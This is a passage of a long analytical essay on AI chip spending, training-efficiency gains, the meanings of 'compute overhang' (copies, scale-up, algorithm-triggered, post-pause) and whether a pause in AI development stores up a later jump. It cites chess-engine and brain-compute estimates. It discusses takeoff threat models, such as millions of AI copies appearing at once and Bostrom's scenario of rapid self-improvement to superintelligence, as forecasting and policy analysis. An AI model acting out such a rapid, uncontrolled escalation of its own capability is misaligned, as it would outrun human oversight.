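The prediction that chip demand would fall was wrong. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital investments, mostly in data centres and chips. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). It was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total.

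The 84% annual growth in spending is equally consistent with e above or below 1, because other things were also raising demand. AI products were earning more, competitors were racing each other, and reinforcement learning had given companies a new use for chips. Suppose efficiency rises 3× a year. With e = 1.5, the efficiency gains alone would multiply spending by 3^0.5, or 1.73, each year, and demand would have to grow only another 6% for other reasons to produce the actual 84%. With e = 0.5, the efficiency gains alone would cut spending to 0.58 of its previous level each year, and demand would have to grow 3.2× for other reasons.

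The causation could also run the other way. Companies that buy more chips can run more experiments, and some of those experiments lead to more efficient methods. The four companies' totals include ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, so they are a crude measure of spending on AI, let alone on training. They do show that spending can rise rapidly alongside large efficiency gains. The industry did not shrink after DeepSeek, so anyone who expects a similar advance to shrink it needs to explain why the result would be different.

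Companies may soon run short of money, the limit that Amodei mentioned. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, nearly as much as the $498 billion in cash they took in from their operations, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had taken in $144 billion more than they invested. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate. They would have to borrow the difference from investors.

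Suppliers also limit how much developers can spend. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Microsoft wanted to spend that money and couldn't, so at least in this case e was at its short-run ceiling.

### How customers respond to cheaper AI

Nobody has published an estimate of e for training, but there are estimates for customers who pay to use AI. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, which change from day to day. When one of these companies cut its price by 1%, its sales rose by slightly more than 1%, an elasticity just above 1.

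Some of those extra sales must have come from competitors offering the same model, so the response should be weaker when every seller cuts its price. The team therefore thinks a Jevons effect is unlikely for the market as a whole in the short run. The response could be much stronger over several years, because companies need time to invent new products around cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that demand responded only weakly to price overall, although people found many new uses for some very cheap, fast models.

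Results for cloud computing are similarly mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and one of about 0.5 from a more recent study. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, and neither is about training.

A more consistent finding is that customers spend much of the saving on something better. In the OpenRouter data, the price of capabilities that were the best in 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers pay per token has hardly changed. They have moved to better models as the old ones became cheap.

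Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by combining price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used to complete it. The total matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes many tokens. They then estimated how fast this cost fell for a fixed score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

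| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| Practice AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The team summarises this as 5× to 10× a year. They attribute about 3× a year to better methods, after limiting the data to open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate uses only 13 prices, and its uncertainty interval includes no improvement.

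Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available on these benchmarks rose by roughly 3× to 18× a year. This estimate is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Costs can rise even as computation gets cheaper. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

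Roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher running costs, and scores had almost stopped rising among models below a fixed cost. Progress in software engineering and mathematics depended much less on spending more per test. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it can improve a model without making each answer more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of using models, so their results don't give a value of e for training. But they suspect the two costs are connected. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each practice problem many times, so if good attempts become longer and more expensive, training does too. Developers would then spend part of any saving on longer attempts.

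### Savings that go to other work

A laboratory doesn't have to put the compute it saves into a larger final run. It can do more post-training, serve more customers or run more experiments. Experiments already took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Serving customers can also use much of the saved compute. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a 2022 account from Meta that its AI systems used more electricity in total even as they became more efficient, because the efficiency encouraged people to develop new uses.

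GPT-5 is the clearest example of a company responding to a large efficiency gain by training a smaller model. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of GPT as for the one before. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models.

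In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI warns that this estimate of a roughly tenfold saving comes from limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required many more experiments, which take longer on a big model, and practice problems OpenAI didn't yet have. It was also short of time, since Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as a disaster. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released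 the result.

However, Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported in the press, that OpenAI's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That budget covers both experiments and final training runs, so if GPT-5's final run was smaller, the extra money went to other research. The size of that run alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was cutting its research spending.

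A hypothetical laboratory uses 20% of its chips for its final training run, 50% for experiments and 30% for customers. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, it gives the final run only 10% and moves the other 10% to experiments. The run has half as many chips, but each does the work of ten before the gain, so the run's effective compute rises fivefold and its e is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. New capabilities arrive seven months sooner, and researchers have a fifth more compute for experiments.

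Epoch AI expected the move to smaller runs to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute used in reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. That would add little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it, so within about a year further growth would require larger training runs again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of text or practice problems.

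For the largest runs, an e between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable in the first year or two after a surprise gain. The fixed stock of chips makes a higher value unlikely, and GPT-5 shows why a laboratory might not reach 1 straight away. With e in that range, capabilities due soon after a surprise tenfold gain would arrive five to ten months earlier. For capabilities due later, e could rise above 1 if investors keep paying for new data centres and chip makers can supply enough chips to fill them.

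## What is a compute overhang, and does one exist now?

Some writers expect a much more abrupt change than a capability arriving five to ten months early, because they think the world may already have far more computing hardware than advanced AI needs. If software is the only thing missing, whoever develops it can use that hardware immediately.

People use the terms "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" for several different situations. A developer that finished a very powerful system today could almost certainly run hundreds of thousands of copies of it immediately. The largest training runs could probably grow about tenfold at short notice, though at great expense. It is much harder to tell whether one new method could make today's chips sufficient for human-level AI.

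### Where the idea came from

A popular argument in the 2000s held that processors as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within another two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what happens if the software takes longer. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), noting that hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. He suspected that AI depended on rare insights, which a larger workforce doesn't produce much faster.

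The two researchers then linked the date of human-level AI to how suddenly its effects would arrive. If hardware is the bottleneck, somebody will build the first such system as soon as the largest computers can barely run it. There will be no spare machines for extra copies, so later progress can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it can run such a system, and whoever writes the software can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. The effects should therefore be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for AI that is both late and gradual.

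Salamon (2011) added that software, unlike a brain, runs faster on better machines, so the first human-level AI might think much faster than a person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued at greater length that there was a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his model of how fast an AI system improves:

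rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because adding machines that already exist is an easy way to make the system more capable. In Bostrom's fastest scenario, an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in minutes to days.

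AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation where, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and therefore stays rare.

Meanwhile the term had picked up another meaning. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that users of the online forum LessWrong wrote mostly in 2012, applies it to new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones. This definition doesn't mention copies.

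### Four things people mean by it

In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, asked people to stop using the term without defining it. When he asked friends what it meant, they gave different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a definition he considers useless. If people had to settle on one meaning, he would choose the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

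His complaint seems right, because each meaning requires different evidence and an efficiency gain affects each one differently. Four of them are worth separating.

| Kind | What is idle | What would release it | Effect of a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment overhang: enough hardware to run very many copies of a powerful system as soon as the first exists | Chips that could run copies but are doing less valuable work | Completion of the first such system | Raises or lowers the number of copies, depending on what gets cheaper |
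| Scale-up overhang: room to make the largest training runs much larger at short notice | Chips and money that a developer could move into one run | A developer's decision to make the move | Makes each added operation worth ten |
| Algorithm-triggered overhang: one new method would make existing hardware sufficient for a far more capable system | The unused potential of chips that run inferior methods | Discovery of the method | Releases a factor of ten |
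| Post-pause overhang: a gap between actual and attainable capability that builds up while development is halted | Chips and ideas that accumulate during the halt | The end of the halt | Widens the gap if it happens during the halt |

The industry as a whole hasn't halted development, so the post-pause kind is hypothetical for now.

### How many copies could a developer run?

A deployment overhang can exist even if the hardware is already serving customers or running experiments, as long as the new system is worth more than that work.

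Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so the cluster that trained a model can run a great many copies. Take a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest on public record, that lasts 100 days. That is 8.6 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. If each copy needs 10^14 operations a second:

copies = (training compute / training time) / compute per copy

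= 1.2 × 10^20 / 10^14

= 1.2 million

A requirement of 10^14 operations a second is realistic for running one copy of a large language model. With 20 tokens of training text per parameter, 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. Running such a model takes about 5.8 trillion operations per token, so each copy would produce around 17 tokens a second, several times as fast as most people read.

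This undermines part of Shulman and Sandberg's argument. They expected few copies if hardware was the bottleneck, because the first system would take up every machine its developer could afford. That holds if the developer can barely afford to run the system, but a developer that can barely afford to train a language model can still run a million copies of it.

A tenfold gain in training efficiency can raise or lower the number of copies that can be run, depending on whether it reduces the number of parameters or the amount of data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, but the compute needed to run each copy depends only on the number of parameters.

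| Result of the tenfold gain | Operations per second per copy | Copies on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 10^14 | 1.2 million |
| Same capability and model size, a tenth of the data | 10^14 | 1.2 million |
| Same capability, with model and data each 3.2× smaller | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.7 million |
| Same capability and data, a tenth of the model size | 10^13 | 12 million |
| A better model of the same size for the full 10^27 FLOP | 10^14 | 1.2 million, each more capable |
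| Same capability and model size, ten months sooner | 10^14 | 0.3 million |

The last row accounts for growth in computing power. If the largest runs grow 5× a year, the biggest cluster ten months earlier is about a quarter of the size, so it can run about a quarter as many copies. A gain that lets a powerful system arrive earlier, without reducing the compute needed to run it, so shrinks the deployment overhang.

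In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that a single gaming PC can probably run a human-level system. If so, the world has had an enormous deployment overhang for years. He therefore disagrees with people who conclude that it would be safer to discover the algorithms for AGI early, while there are fewer chips to run it on, because a few months of chip production would hardly matter.

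A million copies may do less than a million good employees. Graphics chips can perform 100 to 1,000 times as many operations as memory accesses, according to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. When a chip produces text for one user, it must read the model from memory for every token, so most of its arithmetic units are idle. Developers avoid much of this waste by processing many users' requests together, but the chips still fall short of their theoretical speed. A system might also need far more computation for hard problems. If it has to try 100 approaches in parallel to do the work of one good researcher, the 1.2 million copies amount to 12,000 researchers.

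But the calculation counts only the training cluster. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so together the chips could run nearly 7 million copies at 10^14 operations a second each. OpenAI would have to take the chips from customers and experiments, but it would have a strong reason to if the copies could do valuable research. So a large deployment overhang plausibly exists now, even though the leading developers have hardly any idle chips.

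### How much larger could the biggest run be?

The same 1.7 million chips put a rough limit on OpenAI's scale-up overhang. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about twelve times as much as the largest run on public record. To reach that limit, OpenAI would have to stop serving customers, cancel its experiments and coordinate chips spread over many sites. If a company increased the share of its chips used for its final run from a fifth to two fifths, it would only double the run's compute.

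This kind of overhang used to be larger in one respect, because technology companies had more spare money. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several of them could have paid for a training run a hundred times as expensive, though they would have had to wait for the chips. The biggest buyers of data centres now have little spare cash, and chip makers can't meet the demand. Developers who wanted to expand a training run suddenly would therefore mainly have to reassign chips they already have.

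An efficiency gain doesn't create more chips, but it multiplies the effect of a larger training run on existing chips. If a developer found a method ten times as efficient and enlarged its biggest run twelvefold, effective compute would rise 120-fold. At recent growth rates, an increase that large takes about 21 months. A gain can also leave more room to scale up later if the developer responds by training a smaller model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

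That step would take time, because researchers would want to test the method on progressively larger models before committing every chip to it, and the run itself would last months. Competitors and governments might well notice that the company had stopped selling its products.

### The brain as evidence that chips are ample

An overhang triggered by better algorithms is the most worrying kind, because a developer could release it without buying or moving any chips. The usual argument for it starts from the human brain, a physical system that can learn to do science and run companies with a limited amount of computation.

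The first step is to estimate that amount. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between brain cells:

- The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
- A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
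- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying these gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the brain's learning processes plausibly fit within the same range, and that its other chemical and electrical signals add comparatively little.

He also scaled up from parts of the nervous system that computers can imitate, with less consistent results. An old estimate for the retina, which assumes that it only detects edges and motion, implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10^16 to 10^20. Overall, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary below 10%.

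The second step is to multiply by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP a second, a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to reach adult ability. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, 10^24 FLOP would cost under $2 million.

That comparison depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does each second. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, all below the largest known training run. At 10^21 FLOP a second, the total would be 10^30, about 2,000 times as much as that run used. So existing hardware can probably perform as much computation as a lifetime of human learning.

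The third step is the weakest because it assumes that researchers could find a method that learns as efficiently as the brain and works well on computer chips. Carlsmith doesn't claim this, and he warns that creating or training such a system is a substantial further challenge, beyond having a computer fast enough to run it.

### How little hardware might be enough

Byrnes is more optimistic about efficiency than Carlsmith. He thinks 10^14 FLOP a second is more than enough to run a system with the scientific ability of the great mathematician John von Neumann. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run such a system at human speed, after a few years spent improving the algorithm.

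One of his reasons is that simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than reproducing what the machine does. For example, a laptop needs orders of magnitude more computation to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Simulating neurons might be wasteful in the same way. Byrnes also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. Someone trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000 MHz computer, while rougher imitations ran well on 25 MHz machines.

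Other forecasters expected much higher requirements. The median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that a system at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second five years after such a system was first demonstrated. Byrnes thinks that is too high by a factor of at least 3,000, though he notes that passing the Metaculus test takes much less ability than von Neumann had, and a clumsy, oversized language model might pass it.

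Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, goes further and says, in a remark Byrnes quotes, that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually get AGI running on a home computer from 1995. He thinks a superintelligence could run AGI on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim and doubts the second, because a 286 can't address more than 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow to process live video.

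Yudkowsky allowed a hundred or even a thousand years for people to get close to the 1995 computer. His claim is about how efficient methods could ever become, so it gives no reason to expect a jump soon.

If a method did learn as efficiently as the brain, its deployment overhang would be quite different, because the cluster used for training could run few copies of the model. A cluster that can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days could run only 116 copies at 10^15 FLOP a second each. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run nearly 700,000. A small group that discovered the method could therefore do little with it on its own hardware, but might sell it to a company with many more chips, or lose it to one.

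### Objections to the brain argument

A lifetime of learning may be only the last stage of the brain's training. On one view that Byrnes discusses, evolution gave the brain finely tuned machinery, as if it had learned from millions of lifetimes before birth. Researchers would have to reproduce that machinery. If doing so took as much computation as 1,000 lifetimes of learning, the total would be 10^27 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for one lifetime. If it took a million lifetimes' worth, the total would be 10^30.

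Byrnes accepts that some such tuning exists but thinks a small team could replace it by trial and error. The human genome is small and has to describe the whole body, so it can't contain nearly as much detailed knowledge as an adult brain. But a short recipe can be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without agreeing on how its cortex learns.

Finding the method would also take computation. If each serious attempt takes 10^24 FLOP and the thousandth succeeds, the search takes 10^27 FLOP. Large laboratories have enough chips for that. OpenAI's could make nearly 6,000 such attempts in 100 days, so compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. But laboratories have been able to pay for many runs of this size for years and haven't found such a method, which is evidence that it isn't easy to find. They may have missed it because most of their experiments improve existing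 kinds of language models.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* questions how much remains to be discovered. It estimates that a person's brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years of learning, and argues that artificial networks trained with that much compute already capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. If so, existing methods are closer to the brain's efficiency than the argument for a huge overhang assumes, and a new method would improve on them less.

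Another objection, from economics, is based on the long-held argument of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that AI progress will be continuous. Many people compete to build a very valuable technology, so somebody usually builds and sells a worse version before anyone builds the transformative one. A method that made today's chips ample for human-level AI would probably come after one that made them almost ample. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* notes that, on Christiano's view, the takeoff starts before AGI exists.

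Critics of Bostrom made related points. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that the developers of any promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could provide, because using less would mean forgoing profit. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Language models did read a large part of the internet long before anyone considered them human-level, so an AI that reaches that level won't gain much from being set to read it.

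These objections are strong against an overhang of hardware or text that developers already know how to use. They are weaker against an overhang triggered by a new algorithm, where every chip is busy but nobody knows that a much better use exists. Valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. Suitcases, for example, existed for decades before wheeled ones became common, although no technical obstacle prevented them. Such cases are rare in technologies that attract as much investment as AI, but they make it hard to rule out a sudden advance.

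Stein-Perlman objects that saying enough hardware exists means nothing unless one also says which methods developers would use, because with arbitrarily good methods they could train human-level AI on very little hardware. One commenter replied that one can still meaningfully ask how likely researchers are to be one or a few easily found insights away from AGI on a small budget. An answer to that question is a claim about discoveries as well as chips. A forecast such as "there is a 10% chance that by 2030 someone will train a human-level system with 10^25 FLOP" can be wrong, unlike the claim that today's chips are enough if any method is allowed.

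### A world champion on a 1994 PC

People have measured an algorithm-triggered overhang in chess after the fact. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), LessWrong user hippke asked how weak a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

He played Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slower versions of itself and various older programs. To imitate slower computers, he limited the number of positions it could examine. He measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player who is 200 points stronger should score about 76%. He estimated that Stockfish 8 could reach Kasparov's 2850 points on an ordinary desktop PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. He concluded that the overhang in chess had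 been slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

He repeated the work more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors. His revised estimate was that a PC could first have matched Kasparov in 1997. PCs running the programs of their time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the overhang was still close to ten years. The dates are approximate, partly because old computers had much less memory and hippke didn't fully reproduce that limit.

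The hardware for a champion-level PC program therefore existed for nearly a decade before anyone wrote one. Programmers used up this overhang through many small improvements, without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and hippke suspects that it came from a quirk of the rating list.

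Christiano wanted to know how much of this progress would have helped on the old machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he separated the progress into faster computers, better software, and software better suited to faster computers. He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would measure how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware. The second would measure how much the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware.

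In his made-up example, the new program needs 1% of the old hardware in the first match, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The software would then be 100 times as efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times as efficient at the new one. The difference would come from adapting the software to faster machines, an improvement nobody could have used while computers were slow.

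hippke supplied part of the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. A good desktop processor had become only eight times as fast in that period, and those eight times closed between 30% and 50% of the gap in rating. Better software therefore accounted for 50% to 70% of the improvement. He tested only fast games and programs eight years apart, so this doesn't fully answer Christiano's question.

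His other results do suggest a good deal of adaptation, because modern software loses much of its advantage on very slow computers. When hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine per move from 17 million to 9 million, the program lost 14 points. When he halved the number from 8,500 to 4,300, it lost 335 points. Chess programs that use neural networks ran even worse on old processors, and some old machines might not have had enough memory to run them at all. Language models follow a similar pattern, since the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute.

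Developers have filled their data centres with chips designed for the calculations in today's networks. If a new AI method needs far more memory or very different operations, much of that hardware won't suit it, so the compute overhang could be smaller than it appears.

Chess may also be a misleading guide. One commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that people study chess because it has a long, steady record, and that this choice leaves out problems solved by a single breakthrough.

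### How large a jump one method could cause

AI has an algorithm-triggered overhang in the weak sense that any field does while its methods are still improving. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by 3× to 10× a year, then in two to six years today's chips will do what would now take 100 to 1,000 times as many. hippke found a gain of the same size in chess. Forecasts that assume steady algorithmic progress already include this gain.

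A jump would require one method to deliver most of that gain at once, which has little precedent in language models. The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. The Transformer's advantage may have reached several hundredfold, but only as developers scaled up over several years.

Even a thousandfold gain from one method would equal only about two and a half years of progress at recent rates, if capability kept rising with effective compute as it does now. The method could take existing hardware straight from today's models to something far beyond human level only if it also gained much more capability from each tenfold increase in compute. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how much ability would grow if the same process had a thousand times as much compute. Nobody can rule out such a method, and Byrnes thinks a start-up or university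 group could plausibly find it, because researchers collectively run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones.

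## Does pausing AI development store up a later jump?

Hardware could also get ahead of AI if people deliberately paused AI development. If governments banned progress for several years while chip makers carried on as usual, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed than when they stopped, and might make up the lost progress within months. Some people oppose a pause for this reason, preferring gradual progress now to a standstill followed by a jump.

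### Four premises

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger imagines that the whole world bans progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. To expect a dangerous jump at the end, one has to believe that:

1. Hardware keeps improving during the pause.
2. Developers can quickly turn extra hardware into more capable models.
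3. The pause ends completely, so developers can use everything that has piled up.
4. Catching up fast is more dangerous than reaching the same level at a steady pace.

The fourth premise is plausible because safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models. Society would also have to adapt to several years of progress at once, having had nothing new to get used to during the pause.

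*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives another reason to hurry. It argues that a month during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is worth more than a month before it, so it makes sense to give up time now for more time later. A moratorium on large training runs would gain time now but lose time during takeoff, because it would add to the post-pause overhang.

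OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a short version of this argument in February 2023. In it, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". Shulman and Sandberg had reasoned similarly in 2010, when they linked early AI to gradual effects.

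An obvious objection is that anyone who worries about too many chips shouldn't rush to build more, yet OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Altman's sentence was about how fast AI would improve after the first AGI, and that depends partly on how many copies the world's chips could run by then. More chips mean more copies, even if the chips were already in use, so the objection still applies if Altman replies that chips put straight to work don't add to a backlog.

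### A two-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump depends on what carries on during the pause. Suppose training compute normally grows by gC orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by gA. During a pause of T years, the hardware available for training grows at a fraction h of its normal rate, and efficiency at a fraction a. When the pause ends:

jump = T × (h × gC + a × gA)

net delay = T − jump / (gC + gA)

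The jump is the effective compute, in orders of magnitude, that developers gain as soon as they resume. The net delay is how much later AI reaches any given level than it would have without the pause.

The table applies this to a two-year pause, with normal growth of 5× a year for compute and 3× for efficiency. At half speed, hardware gains half as many orders of magnitude a year, so it grows 2.2× instead of 5×. These are illustrative calculations, not a published forecast.

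| Hardware growth | Efficiency research | Jump in orders of magnitude | Jump as a factor | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2.4 | 225× | None |
| Half speed | Normal | 1.7 | 45× | 0.6 years |
| Normal | Stops | 1.4 | 25× | 0.8 years |
| Half speed | Half speed | 1.2 | 15× | 1 year |
| Half speed | Stops | 0.7 | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Stops | Stops | 0 | None | 2 years |

The jump, measured in years of normal progress, and the net delay always add up to two years, so a pause that stores up a big jump delays AI very little. AI does not end up more advanced in any row than it would have been without the pause, so someone who thinks a pause would make things worse is relying heavily on the fourth premise.

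With hardware growing at half speed, the delay is 1.4 years if efficiency research stops and 0.6 years if it continues.

The first row is probably too pessimistic about pauses, because only part of the 5× trend comes from better chips. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018: the number of chips per cluster grew 1.7× a year, the length of training runs 1.5×, and the speed of chips 1.4×. Training runs don't keep getting longer during a pause. If developers came back with the same budget, they would gain only from cheaper chips. At Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, that gain would be 2.2× after two years. If research stopped as well, the net delay would be 1.7 years.

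Developers also couldn't use a 225-fold increase immediately. Bigger models need new experiments and practice problems, which OpenAI was short of when it made GPT-5. A pause that stopped this preparation would leave developers with more chips than they knew how to use.

Anthropic provided a small real example in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued.

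Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and publishes policy proposals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model to estimate that this delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His estimate roughly agrees with the first row of the table, where everything but training continues and the delay is zero. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, which could slow its research for longer than six weeks.

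A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway.

In the same model, restrictions on research have a much larger effect. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. His estimates are medians of wide distributions, and he assumes that companies would apply the rule to every small improvement from January 2027.

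### Looking for precedents

Heninger looked for other technologies that had jumped after a pause. He checked several hundred graphs from 135 entries in a database of costs and production quantities and from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress. To count, a technology had to grow steadily, pause, and then grow rapidly back to its old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to explain the recovery.

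The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. The Second World War had diverted factories to other work, but it also produced jet engines, which private buyers couldn't easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the pre-war trend. Hardly anyone was spending money on very fast cars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and spread the gains over more years.

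On a graph, progress in optical cables looks more like the predicted jump, but no outside force caused the pause before it. The next generation of cables required three changes at once, where earlier generations had usually required one, so it took longer to develop and brought a larger gain.

Prohibition is a clearer case of a ban that ended. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while other countries kept producing it and American industry in general improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable data on production costs before and after. But Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

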